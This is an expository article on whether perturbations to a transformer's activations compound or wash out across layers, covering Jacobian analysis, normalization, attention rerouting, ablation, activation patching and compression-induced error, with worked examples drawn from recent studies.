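# Do perturbations to a transformer's internal state compound or wash out?

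## What a perturbation is and how its growth is measured

The transformer is a type of neural network and the standard architecture for building large language models (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Speech and Language Processing*). It turns input text into a prediction by computing many intermediate vectors, called activations. A perturbation is a change to some of these activations, compared with their values in an undisturbed run. Some perturbations are accidental, such as when hardware rounds a number. Researchers introduce others deliberately, by removing a component to find out what it contributes or by pushing the activations in a chosen direction to change how the model behaves. The change feeds into later computation, where it may grow, stay roughly the same size, or shrink until the output is what the model would have produced anyway.

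### The parts of a transformer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first turns each token into a vector, with several hundred entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to what was there before. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, writes this as

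$$x^{\ell+1} = x^{\ell} + f^{\ell}(x^{\ell}),$$

where $x^{\ell}$ holds the vectors at all token positions after $\ell$ layers and $f^{\ell}$ is the update that the next layer computes. The running vector at each position is the residual stream. It is a plain sum: the vector for the original token plus the output of every layer so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, draw the consequence that information, once added, stays in the stream unless a later layer deletes it. The same goes for a disturbance. It does not fade just because more layers have gone by; some later layer has to add something that cancels it.

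A layer's update comes from attention and from an MLP. Attention moves information between positions, using several heads that work in parallel. At each position, a head computes a query, a key and a value vector from the residual stream. It takes the dot product of the query with the keys at its own and all earlier positions, turns these dot products into weights that add up to one, and adds the weighted average of the values (after one more matrix multiplication) to the stream. Heads have no access to later positions, so information only moves forward in the text. The MLP, short for multilayer perceptron, is a small network that processes each position separately.

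The model normalizes, or rescales, a copy of the residual stream before attention, before the MLP and again before the output. The stream itself keeps its length. The common variant RMSNorm divides a vector $x$ with $d$ entries by its root mean square, $\sigma(x) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i^2}$, and multiplies each entry by a learned constant. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean.

After the last layer, the model normalizes the vector at the final position and multiplies it by an output matrix. This gives each candidate next token a score, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. One run from input tokens to logits is a forward pass. To write text, the model picks a token, appends it to the input and runs again. Greedy decoding always picks the token with the highest logit. The model can also draw the token at random, with a temperature setting that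 controls how often unlikely tokens come up. Farid treats greedy decoding as the limit of zero temperature. Greedy decoding suits perturbation experiments because, rounding aside, two runs from the same state give the same text, so any difference between a perturbed run and an unperturbed one comes from the perturbation.

Software stores the keys and values of past tokens in the KV cache so that it can run only the newest token through the layers, instead of reprocessing the whole text for each new token. *kv cache*, an explainer on Sebastian Raschka's website, points out that past queries need no storage because later tokens use earlier keys and values but never earlier queries.

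### Two routes for a disturbance

In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) distinguish a vertical trajectory, which follows one token up through the layers, from a horizontal trajectory, which follows the newest token from one generation step to the next. A disturbance can travel along both.

Suppose that noise changes the residual stream at the fifth token, just after layer 10 of a 30-layer model. The change passes through layers 11 to 30 at that position and reaches the logits for the sixth token. It also alters the keys and values that those layers compute and cache for the fifth token. When the model processes later tokens, attention in those layers reads the altered entries, so the change spreads to the sixth position, the seventh, and so on. Layers 1 to 10 at the later positions are unaffected as long as the model emits the same tokens. Once the change alters an emitted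 token, the model's input is different, and the computation differs from layer 1 onward.

The cache can carry a small disturbance forward as a small change, but an emitted token either changes or stays the same. If the top two logits are 10.0 and 9.5, a disturbance that lowers the first by 0.4 relative to the second leaves the token unchanged, while one that lowers it by 0.6 changes the token. If the software discards the cache and recomputes past positions from the text, a disturbance applied once survives only through its effect on the tokens already emitted.

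### Kinds of perturbation

The simplest perturbation is random noise. In *Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity*, Jing, Wu and colleagues (2026) replace the output $h$ of one layer with $h + \eta\,\|h\|\,\xi$, where $\xi$ is a random vector of length one. With $\eta = 0.01$, the added noise is one hundredth as long as $h$. Jaca and colleagues instead perturb the prompt by adding a random displacement of fixed length to its token vectors.

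Rounding adds unintended noise to activations because computers store them with limited precision, often 16 bits. The error depends on the order of the arithmetic. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (2026) compares 16-bit runs with and without a KV cache, which would give identical results in exact arithmetic. *MarginGate* (2026) studies another source of noise, the number of requests that a server processes together in one batch.

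Compression usually causes larger errors. Quantization stores weights or cached keys and values in fewer bits, pruning sets some weights to zero, and some methods drop whole layers. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compares nine families of such changes, including random noise added to the weights. Cache eviction, which discards the stored entries of some past tokens, is also a form of compression. Unlike a single injection of noise, compression typically adds new error at many layers and tokens, so a rise in total error with depth does not by itself show that any layer amplifies error. Jing and colleagues therefore separate the error that pruning causes inside a layer from the error that the layer inherits, and they isolate the inherited part by injecting noise at one layer at a time.

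Ablation replaces the output of a component, such as an attention head or an MLP, during a forward pass. Zero ablation uses zeros as the replacement, mean ablation uses the component's average output over a dataset, and resample ablation uses its output on an unrelated input. The perturbation is the difference between the original output and the replacement, so its size and direction depend on the choice of replacement.

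In activation patching, the replacement activation comes from a run on a matched input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of finding where a model stores its knowledge about landmarks. A researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting one activation, such as the output of one MLP, with the saved version. The researcher then measures how much the logits for "Rome" and "Paris" change. Because the prompts differ only in the landmark, the patch preserves what the activation encodes about the language and sentence form, whereas zero ablation would not. Copying an activation from a run with the right behavior into a run without it is called denoising, and it tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behavior. Noising copies in the opposite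 direction to test whether the activation is necessary for the behavior.

Steering changes a model's behavior in a particular way by adding a chosen direction, the steering vector, to the residual stream. The experimenter wants this perturbation to persist.

A wrong token in the context perturbs the model through its input. Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, corrupt prompts with typos, scanning errors and homophones, among other things. A mistake in the model's own output acts the same way, because it is part of the input from the next step on.

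### Direct and total effect

After an ablation, part of the change in the output comes from the missing component itself and part from later components that used its output. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, separate the two with definitions from causal analysis. The total effect is the change in a logit when the component's output changes and everything after it responds. The direct effect is the change when every other component keeps the output it had in the intact run. Because the residual stream is a sum, the direct effect has a simple formula. If the ablation replaces output $a$ by $\tilde a$, the direct effect on the logit of token $i$ is

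$$\mathrm{DE} = \frac{(\tilde a - a)\cdot w_i}{\sigma},$$

where $w_i$ is the direction in the output matrix that belongs to token $i$ (with the learned constants of the normalization folded in) and $\sigma$ is the final normalization factor, which stays at its value from the intact run. Only components at the same position as the prediction have a direct effect. Anything at an earlier position has to pass through attention first.

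Many papers also use "direct effect" for a component's contribution in the intact model, $a \cdot w_i/\sigma$. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, consider a head that contributes 0.5 to the logit of the correct token. If ablating the head lowers the logit by 0.5, later components have on balance neither added to the drop nor reduced it. A drop of 0.8 would mean that the damage grew downstream, while a drop of 0.2 would mean that something made up the other 0.3, which is self-repair.

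### The yardsticks

Researchers usually measure the effect of noise or steering by comparing the disturbed state with the undisturbed one. Let $h$ be the undisturbed state at some layer and $\tilde h$ the disturbed one. The absolute distance is $\|\tilde h - h\|$, and relative drift is that distance divided by $\|h\|$. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between $h$ and $\tilde h$, so it doesn't depend on their lengths. Jaca and colleagues remark that no measure of distance is canonical in such spaces, and they compute several.

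The choice of measure can determine whether a perturbation appears to grow or shrink. Suppose the undisturbed state has length 100 at the layer where the disturbance enters and length 400 at the last layer, while the difference between the two runs grows from length 1 to length 2. Absolute distance doubles, but relative drift halves, from 1% to 0.5%. Cosine distance depends on the direction of the difference. If the difference is perpendicular to the state at both layers, cosine distance falls to a quarter of its initial value, from about 0.00005 to 0.0000125, because it is roughly proportional to the square of the angle when the angle is small. If the difference lies along the state, cosine distance is zero throughout.

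If the later layers had ignored the disturbance and made exactly the same updates as in the undisturbed run, the difference would have stayed at 1, and relative drift would have dropped to 0.25% without any layer correcting anything. The rise to 2 therefore shows that the later layers responded and, on balance, enlarged the difference. But each block receives its input normalized to a standard length, and the disturbance now makes up half the share of that input that it did at first. Jing and colleagues use relative drift because hidden states in trained transformers grow much longer with depth, which inflates absolute error in the later layers. The drawback is that relative drift can fall just because the hidden state has grown.

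Some experiments track one quantity instead of the whole state. *Subliminal Clocks* (2026) studies language models that refine a whole text in repeated steps. It uses probes, small models that estimate a quantity from the activations, and counts a steering perturbation as corrected if the probe's estimate returns to its undisturbed value in deeper layers. This test is narrower because the state may still differ in ways the probe does not measure.

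At the output, the standard measure is the KL divergence between the undisturbed next-token probabilities $p$ and the disturbed ones $q$,

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)},$$

which is zero when they agree. For a small change $\Delta z$ in the logits, Felicio shows, KL is about half the variance of $\Delta z$ under $p$. It therefore grows with the square of the disturbance, whereas the gap between the top two logits moves in proportion to it. Take a model with only two candidate tokens and a gap of 0.5. Narrowing the gap by 0.1 gives a KL of about 0.0012, and narrowing it by 0.2 gives 0.0048, four times as much, with the same token on top both times. A shift of 0.6 gives 0.044 and changes the token.

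One can count changed tokens either on a fixed text or while each run continues its own text. Felicio scores the original and the compressed model on one fixed text, so that each comparison starts from the same context. Jaca and colleagues let each run continue its own text and record the first-divergence time, which is the number of tokens until the two runs first choose differently. *Divergence Timing and Cumulative Disagreement under KV-Cache Eviction* (2026) also measures how much the runs disagree after that point, because a late split is not necessarily a brief one. Distances between internal states are hard to interpret after the split, because the runs are then processing different words and a large distance no longer shows that error had been building up. *MarginGate* therefore lines up its runs at the first changed token.

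Task accuracy is the measure furthest removed from the perturbation itself. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) class it as a capability metric and distinguish it from distance metrics such as KL divergence, which compare a modified model with the original. If a perturbation makes 50 right answers wrong and 50 wrong answers right on a 1,000-question test, accuracy stays the same even though 10% of the answers have switched between right and wrong.

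"Compound", "persist" and "wash out" therefore need a definition for each yardstick.

| Yardstick | Compounds | Persists | Washes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute distance | Larger at the last layer than where the disturbance entered | About the same at both | Falls to the level of rounding error |
| Relative drift | Last-layer value divided by entry value is above 1 | The ratio is about 1 | The ratio falls toward 0 |
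| Cosine distance | The angle between the two states widens with depth | The angle stays about the same | The states point the same way again |
| KL divergence, on a fixed text | Rises at tokens further from the disturbance | Stays level above zero | Returns to about zero |
| Changed tokens, each run on its own text | The share of differing tokens rises as the text gets longer | The share stays level | No token changes, or the texts come to agree again |
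| Task accuracy | The gap to the undisturbed model widens with longer tasks | The gap stays the same | The gap closes |

Published usage is looser than the usage in the last column. Jing and colleagues call a disturbance absorbed whenever its ratio for relative drift is below 1, even if it keeps 90% of its relative size. The ratio also compares only the end with the beginning, so drift that rises from 1% to 5% and falls back to 1% has a ratio of 1, even though it was five times its initial value in the middle layers. For cosine distance, Labiosa and colleagues report the share of the initial divergence that is gone by the last layer and the slope of the trend across layers.

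A description of growth should also include the number of layers. In chaos theory, the Lyapunov exponent is a growth rate defined over unlimited time, but a forward pass has between 6 and about 100 layers, and Farid concludes that only finite-time versions of such measures apply. A disturbance that grows by 5% per layer is about 4 times its original size after 30 layers and about 130 times after 100.

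## What the mathematics of a layer predicts

A small enough disturbance passes through a layer as if the layer multiplied it by a matrix. Let $\delta^{\ell}$ be the difference between the disturbed and undisturbed residual streams after $\ell$ layers. The next layer adds an update to each stream, and the two updates differ by roughly $J^{\ell}\delta^{\ell}$. Here $J^{\ell}$ is the Jacobian of the update, the matrix of rates at which each entry of the update changes with each entry of the input. The difference after the layer is therefore

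$$\delta^{\ell+1} \approx (I + J^{\ell})\,\delta^{\ell}.$$

The identity matrix $I$ stands for the stream, which carries the disturbance forward unchanged, and $J^{\ell}$ for the layer's response to it. Over $L$ layers the matrices multiply:

$$\delta^{L} \approx (I + J^{L-1})\cdots(I + J^{1})(I + J^{0})\,\delta^{0}.$$

A perturbation that grows by 5% in each of 32 layers ends up $1.05^{32} \approx 4.8$ times its original length, while one that shrinks by 5% per layer ends up at $0.95^{32} \approx 0.19$ times. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) expresses such growth as a finite-time Lyapunov exponent, which is the logarithm of the total stretch divided by the number of layers. The exponent is about 0.049 in the first case and −0.051 in the second.

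A real layer stretches some directions and shrinks others, so it has no single factor. The factors for a matrix's main perpendicular directions are its singular values, and the largest is its spectral norm. Multiplying the spectral norms of all the layers gives an upper limit on growth, but actual growth can be far lower. Suppose one layer doubles horizontal disturbances and halves vertical ones, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a spectral norm of 2, so the limit is 4, but together they leave every disturbance at its original length. *MSign* (2026), a study of training failures, contains a theorem that the product of the layers' matrices grows exponentially with depth if every layer stretches strongly and the directions it stretches into line up well enough with those the next layer stretches most.

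Emadi (2026), in *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability*, multiplies out the product, counting attention and the MLP as separate blocks:

$$\prod_k (I + J_k) = I + \sum_k J_k + R_{\geq 2}.$$

The first term, the identity, carries the disturbance straight to the end and produces the direct effect. The sum contains each block's response to the original disturbance, and $R_{\geq 2}$ contains responses to earlier responses. These other terms may cancel the identity term, so the disturbance may not survive. The older design, which normalizes the stream itself after each addition, has no identity term.

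### Normalization

Each block first normalizes its input, so its Jacobian is the Jacobian of attention or the MLP multiplied by that of normalization. For RMSNorm without its learned constants, Jaca and colleagues give

$$J_{\mathrm{RMS}} = \frac{1}{\sigma(x)}\left(I - \frac{xx^{\top}}{\|x\|^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma(x)$ is again the root mean square of the state's entries. The bracket deletes the part of the disturbance that is parallel to the state, because moving along the state changes only its length and normalization discards length. The factor in front divides what remains by the state's scale.

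In a model with 4,096 entries per vector, a state of length 256 has $\sigma = 4$, so a perpendicular disturbance of length 1 reaches the block with length 0.25. A state of length 32 has $\sigma = 0.5$, and the same disturbance arrives with length 2. Jaca and colleagues describe normalization as the operation that counteracts expansion, but this holds only where the state is large enough. In practice, RMSNorm adds a small constant $\varepsilon$ under the square root to avoid dividing by zero. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, derives the full Jacobian, in which a fraction $\varepsilon/(\sigma^2+\varepsilon)$ of the parallel part survives. This fraction is close to zero for ordinary states.

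The parallel part of the disturbance remains in the residual stream. After the block adds its update, the state points in a slightly different direction, so part of that disturbance is now perpendicular to the state and passes through the next normalization.

### Attention

Let the rows of $X$ be the normalized vectors at the $N$ token positions, and let $A$ hold the attention weights of one head. The head's output is $Y = AXW_VW_O$, where $W_V$ and $W_O$ are its value and output matrices. Jaca and colleagues split its response to a disturbance $\delta X$ into two terms:

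$$\delta Y = A\,(\delta X)\,W_VW_O + (\delta A)\,X\,W_VW_O.$$

In the first term, the attention weights stay fixed and the head averages the disturbances at the positions it reads. The disturbance each position receives is at most the largest of these multiplied by the spectral norm of $W_VW_O$. The combined length of the disturbances across all positions (the root of their summed squares) can still grow. If 100 later tokens attend only to one disturbed token, each gets a full copy, and the combined length is ten times that of a single copy. Emadi shows that the averaging step can increase the combined length by a factor of up to $\sqrt{N}$ but never increases the largest disturbance at any single token.

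The second term is rerouting, in which the disturbance changes the attention scores and the head reads from different places. The softmax turns a row of scores into weights $a$, and its Jacobian is $\mathrm{diag}(a) - aa^{\top}$. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proved that this matrix multiplies the size of a change in scores by at most 1/2. For two tokens with weights $a$ and $1-a$, the factor is $2a(1-a)$, which is 0.5 for an even split, 0.18 at 90% to 10%, and about 0.02 at 99% to 1%. A small disturbance therefore does little to reroute a head that already puts nearly all its weight on one token. Real heads can come close to the limit. Across 100 prompts from a question-answering dataset, Nair found a largest factor of 0.4999 in GPT-2 and 0.4995 in Qwen3-8B. These are maxima over all heads and tokens, so they do not describe a typical head.

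Attention can become more concentrated without becoming less sensitive, because its sensitivity depends on whether the weights can be split into two groups with nearly equal totals. In three training runs of 774-million-parameter models, Emadi saw the average largest weight in a row rise from 0.010 to 0.174. The median row in every sampled layer still stayed close to the maximum sensitivity, measured as the total weight that moves per unit of change in the scores.

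A bound on how much the softmax amplifies a change does not bound attention as a whole. The scores are dot products, so a change in the query changes them in proportion to the size of the keys. The resulting shift in attention weights then changes the output in proportion to the distance between the values. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves that dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant, meaning that no fixed number caps the ratio of output change to input change. The proof uses a token at zero, which attends equally to every token. In one dimension, with all weight matrices equal to 1, this token's output changes at a rate equal to the variance of the tokens plus $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of tokens. The rate is 67 for tokens at 0, 10 and −10, and 6,667 for tokens at 0, 100 and −100.

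Inside a transformer, the inputs cannot spread out like this because normalization limits their length. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) confirms that attention has local bounds but no global one. Emadi's bound for limited inputs has a mixing part that depends only on the value and output matrices, and a rerouting part that grows with the square of the input's size. The bound in *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023), which uses the combined length over all tokens, grows no faster than the square root of the sequence length.

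Jaca and colleagues measured these quantities in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a 28-layer reasoning model, and found the same qualitative results in the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4-mini-instruct. The entropy of the attention weights was between 0.4 and 0.8 of its maximum, so heads had not concentrated on single tokens and rerouting remained active. The spectral norm of the attention Jacobian over the whole sequence exceeded 1 at every layer and grew roughly like $\sqrt{N}$. The paper links this growth to rerouting, but fixed averaging can produce the same scaling when many tokens attend to the same one, so the measurement does not separate the two terms.

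### The MLP and the residual connection

The MLP in these models computes $W_{\mathrm{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\mathrm{gate}}x)\odot(W_{\mathrm{up}}x)\big)$, where SiLU is a smooth function applied to each entry and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Its Jacobian is

$$J_{\mathrm{MLP}} = W_{\mathrm{down}}\left[\mathrm{diag}(s)\,W_{\mathrm{up}} + \mathrm{diag}(d)\,W_{\mathrm{gate}}\right],$$

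with $s = \mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\mathrm{gate}}x)$ and $d = (W_{\mathrm{up}}x)\odot\mathrm{SiLU}'(W_{\mathrm{gate}}x)$. The weights are the same for every input, while $s$ and $d$ depend on which hidden units the current token activates. One MLP can therefore amplify a disturbance strongly at one token and weakly at another.

Jaca and colleagues found that the spectral norm of this matrix exceeds 1 at every layer. They also computed $\bar\lambda = \|J\|_F^2/D$, the average factor by which the MLP multiplies the *squared* length of a randomly oriented disturbance. Here $\|J\|_F^2$ is the sum of the matrix's squared entries and $D$ is the width of the stream. This factor exceeds 1 in all but the first few layers and rises toward the end of the network. A formula that uses only the sizes of the weight matrices and the average squares of $s$ and $d$ predicts it closely, except in the second and third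 layers, where a few outlier tokens raise the average.

These figures describe the MLP's response to its normalized input, so they do not show by themselves that a whole layer enlarges disturbances. Normalization has already divided the disturbance by $\sigma$, and the residual connection, which adds the block's output to the stream, brings in the original disturbance again. With $J_F$ for the Jacobian of a block including its normalization,

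$$\|(I+J_F)\delta\|^2 = \|\delta\|^2 + \|J_F\delta\|^2 + 2\,\delta^{\top}J_F\delta.$$

Only the last term can be negative, so a block shrinks a disturbance only if its response points far enough in the opposite direction. If the disturbance has length 1 and the response has length 0.3, the result has length 1.3 when the two point the same way, 0.7 when they are opposed, and 1.04 when they are perpendicular. Unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, so a block that responds in an unrelated direction makes the disturbance slightly longer. After 32 such blocks, the disturbance is about four times as long.

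The state grows for the same reason, so relative drift depends on whether the disturbance or the state grows faster. Suppose updates are perpendicular to the state and responses are perpendicular to the disturbance, and let $\sigma = 1$. A block whose output has a root mean square of 0.5 lengthens the state by a factor of $\sqrt{1.25} \approx 1.12$. If the block stretches disturbances by a factor of 0.6, adding its response lengthens the disturbance by a factor of $\sqrt{1.36} \approx 1.17$, and relative drift rises by about 4%. With a stretch of 0.4, relative drift would fall. Under these assumptions, relative drift grows when the stretch exceeds the root mean square of the block's output. That value may be above or below 1, so a Jacobian norm above 1 is neither necessary nor sufficient for relative drift to grow.

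### From random networks to trained ones

Theorists first studied this balance in networks with random weights. According to Jaca and colleagues' summary of this work, random feedforward networks have an ordered phase, in which disturbances shrink exponentially with depth, and a chaotic phase, in which they grow exponentially. Only networks near the boundary between the two, called the edge of chaos, train well. Residual connections soften the transition, so disturbances grow or shrink as a power of depth instead of exponentially. Later work on transformers found that normalization pushes them toward the boundary, where the largest Lyapunov exponent is near zero and each layer typically multiplies a disturbance by a factor near 1.

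Training changes the picture. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed the Jacobian of every layer in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B for 1,000 samples of Wikipedia text. They found that early layers are strongly non-normal. A normal matrix, such as a symmetric one, has perpendicular eigenvectors, and its eigenvalues fully determine how much it can stretch a vector. In a non-normal matrix the eigenvalues can all indicate decay while some vectors grow for a long time. Take

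$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 2 \\ 0 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both eigenvalues of the matrix are 0.9. A disturbance along the first axis shrinks by 10% per step, to 0.03 of its original length after 32 steps. A disturbance along the second axis also adds to the component along the first axis at every step, so it grows before it shrinks. It reaches 2.2 times its original length after one step, peaks at about 7.8 times around the tenth, and is still 2.4 times after 32. It approaches zero only after many more steps. A transformer has a limited number of layers, each with a different matrix, so such temporary growth can still be present at the output.

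Fernando and Guitchounts measure normality by the overlap between the 64 input directions that a layer stretches most and the 64 output directions it stretches them into. The overlap is 1 for a symmetric matrix and about 0.016 for unrelated directions. In Llama it rises from 0.04 at layer 2 to about 0.70 at layer 29, and the other two models show the same trend. Without the identity, the overlap stays below about 0.20 at every layer. The late layers are therefore nearly symmetric mostly because the identity makes up a growing share of their Jacobians, while the blocks remain non-normal.

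The paper also reports that about 98% of the eigenvalues come in complex pairs, which indicate rotation. A random matrix of the same size would have about 99%, so this figure alone is not evidence of learned structure.

Multiplying the layers together concentrates the stretching in a few directions. Fernando and Guitchounts measure this with the effective rank, which counts the directions that carry most of the product's total squared stretch. It is about 436 out of 4,096 for Llama's last layer alone and 6.7 for all 32 layers together. For the full products of Gemma and OLMo, it is 5.9 and about 42. Effective rank compares directions with one another and ignores overall scale, so it doesn't establish that only about seven of Llama's directions survive, as the paper puts it. A product that stretched seven directions a thousandfold and left the other 4,089 untouched would also have an effective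 rank of about 7. The low effective rank does show that random disturbances end up pointing in a few favored directions, and they could still grow strongly along them.

To find the cause, the researchers split each Jacobian into its eigenvalues and its non-normal part and scaled only the non-normal part. Removing it raised Llama's effective rank from 7.1 to 45.4, and doubling it lowered the rank to 2.5. Replacing it with random numbers of the same total size raised the rank to 216, so the bottleneck depends on the non-normal part's learned structure, not just its size. The non-normal part also increased the overall size of the product by several orders of magnitude, which fits the two-by-two example.

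OLMo's developers published its random starting weights, and these separate the effects of training from those of the architecture:

| Property | OLMo before training | OLMo after training | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap in late layers | 0.98 | 0.86 | Mostly architectural |
| Overlap in middle layers | 0.95 | 0.65 | Non-normality is learned |
| Overlap in early layers | 0.64 | 0.43 | Non-normality is partly learned |
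| Effective rank of the full product | About 326 | About 42 | Bottleneck is largely learned |
| Match between one layer's main output directions and the next layer's main input directions | 0.016 (chance) | 0.032 | Weak match is mostly architectural |

The last row is relevant to how close growth comes to the product of spectral norms. Growth should stay well below the product if the directions one layer stretches into hardly match those the next layer stretches most. Training strengthens the match in OLMo's middle blocks, to between 0.09 and 0.15 once the identity is removed, but Llama has no such peak.

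Two features of the method limit what these results imply for ordinary text. Fernando and Guitchounts passed each vector through an isolated layer as if it were the only token. A lone token attends only to itself whatever its scores are, so the rerouting term is zero and nothing travels between positions. They also computed the eigenvalues and overlaps from the average Jacobian over the 1,000 samples. Ostrow and colleagues found that the singular values of average and individual Jacobians differ markedly in four open models. For example, a quarter turn to the left and a quarter turn to the right each preserve length, but their average is the zero matrix.

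### Limits of the small-perturbation picture

Worst-case bounds hold for disturbances of any size, but they are too loose to predict what a model does. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained 145-million-parameter transformers with limits on their weights and without layer normalization. A model with a guaranteed bound below 10 predicted 21% of tokens correctly. To match the 39.4% of an ordinary baseline, they had to let the bound rise to $10^{264}$. Yet the largest activation in that model on a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline. The bound multiplies the worst case of every component, and no text in the batch came near producing all of them at once.

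The product of Jacobians describes the actual state, but only for small disturbances. Khemais shows that when an ablated head changes the input to the MLP in its own layer, the error of the linear prediction is at most a constant times the square of the change. Doubling the change therefore doubles the predicted response but can quadruple the error. Jaca and colleagues tested the linear prediction by disturbing one token's vector by varying amounts. In the middle layers, the resulting difference grew as the initial size to the power 0.993 ± 0.007, where exact proportionality would give 1. The relation did not hold for very small disturbances because 16-bit rounding set a floor of roughly 0.0005.

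For large disturbances, the linear prediction can be too large or too small. RMSNorm responds less than predicted. For a perpendicular disturbance three times as long as the state, the Jacobian predicts a change three times as long as the normalized state. The perpendicular part of the result is actually 0.95 times as long as the normalized state, and it can never be longer than that state. Attention can respond far more than predicted. Suppose a head scores one token 5 points above the only other token, which gives it 99.3% of the weight. If a disturbance changes the gap by 10 points, so that the other token leads by 5, the Jacobian predicts that about 7% of the weight will move, but 99% does.

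## Noise injected at one layer: when it grows and when it is absorbed

Jing and colleagues added random noise to the output of one layer of LLaMA-2-7B, a 32-layer model, and tracked the relative drift through the later layers. Their measurements suggest that the factor by which a disturbance grows or shrinks depends on its size, which would not happen if layers responded to disturbances in exact proportion.

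The noise had a norm 1% of the hidden state's, which is about the size of the error from pruning a layer. Noise added in early layers grew, while noise added in middle and late layers shrank steadily until the end of the network. In those later layers, the cosine distance between the disturbed and undisturbed states also shrank, so the disturbed state turned back toward the undisturbed one. Layers only a few positions apart in the middle of the network gave quite different results, so depth alone did not predict how much of the noise disappeared.

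The researchers then cut the noise to 0.01%, keeping the layer and random direction fixed. Relative drift grew steadily with depth whether the noise entered at layer 1, 12 or 24, even though middle and late layers had absorbed the larger noise.

Jing and colleagues think nonlinearity is the most plausible explanation for the reversal. In their account, small noise follows the product of Jacobians, which stretches it, while 1% noise is large enough for normalization, the softmax and the MLP's activation function to pull the state back toward states the network normally produces. Normalization alone can contribute little to this. For a perpendicular disturbance 1% as long as the state, RMSNorm's response is only 0.005% smaller than the linear prediction. The difference is larger at tokens with unusually short states, because the experiment scales the noise to the length of the whole batch.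 Even so, most of the reversal would have to come from attention and the MLP.

### The drift ratio

To compare layers, Jing and colleagues define a drift ratio for each injection layer $\ell$,

$$r_\ell = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{R_L}{R_\ell}\right],$$

where $R_\ell$ is the relative drift at the injection layer, $R_L$ is the relative drift at the last layer, and the average runs over a small set of texts. A ratio above 1 means amplification and a ratio below 1 means absorption.

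If 1% noise enters at layer 20 and the relative drift at layer 32 is 0.6%, the drift ratio is 0.6. The noise counts as absorbed even if the absolute distance between the runs has grown.

The ratio also depends on how many layers remain. A ratio of 0.6 over 12 layers is a loss of about 4% per layer. Noise that shrank at the same rate from layer 30 would have a ratio of 0.92, so a ratio close to 1 near the end of the network is little evidence of how strongly those layers damp noise.

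Jing and colleagues used the ratio to decide how many weights to prune from each layer, removing fewer from layers with higher ratios while keeping the total at 70%. In LLaMA-2-7B, using the ratio to adjust an existing allocation method lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 30.6 to 23.2. A random adjustment raised it to 36.7. The ratio is therefore somewhat informative about real pruning damage, although the ratio-based adjustment slightly raised perplexity in LLaMA-2-13B, from 16.69 to 16.73.

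The pruning results do not settle whether errors accumulate or fade. *Determining Layer-wise Sparsity for Large Language Models Through a Theoretical Perspective* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a competing method that prunes early layers more lightly, on the assumption that errors accumulate. In Jing and colleagues' own comparison, this method reached a perplexity of 22.0 on the same LLaMA-2-7B test.

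### How total error rises while single errors shrink

Huang and colleagues prove that a larger error in one pruned layer raises the lower bound on the error in the next, but this does not mean that the error grows from layer to layer. Jing and colleagues accept that total error rises with depth in a pruned model, but attribute the rise to the many new errors that pruning adds along the way. Later layers may partly absorb each of these errors.

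A recurrence from Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, makes the arithmetic explicit. Let $E_\ell$ be the squared relative drift entering layer $\ell$. Then

$$E_{\ell+1} \approx G_\ell E_\ell + Q_\ell,$$

where $G_\ell$ is the factor by which the layer multiplies the inherited error and $Q_\ell$ is the new error that it adds. Suppose every layer adds an error of 1%, so $Q = 0.0001$, and shrinks the inherited error by 5%, so $G = 0.95^2 \approx 0.90$. The total error is 1% after one layer, 2.6% after ten and 3.1% after 32. Over the same stretch, the error from the first layer falls to a fifth of its original size. If the layers passed errors on unchanged, the total would reach 5.7%.

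Zhou and colleagues measured both terms in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters after compressing their weights to 3 bits. They obtained $G$ by running the compressed model's hidden states through the corresponding original layer, which adds no new error. The smaller models amplified inherited error throughout their middle layers. The larger ones mostly preserved it or damped it slightly, except at isolated layers that amplified it strongly. Inherited error made up most of the total at every depth, so how a layer changed that error mattered more than the new error it added.

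Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, traced the damping to the term that can be negative, which measures whether a block's response points against the disturbance. They rounded the weights of Qwen3-32B to 4 bits and compared the hidden states of the original and rounded models on the same text. In 82.5% of the blocks, the error the block added pointed partly against the error it inherited. Nearly all of this opposition came from the blocks' responses to their disturbed inputs, and less than 0.1% came directly from the rounded weights.

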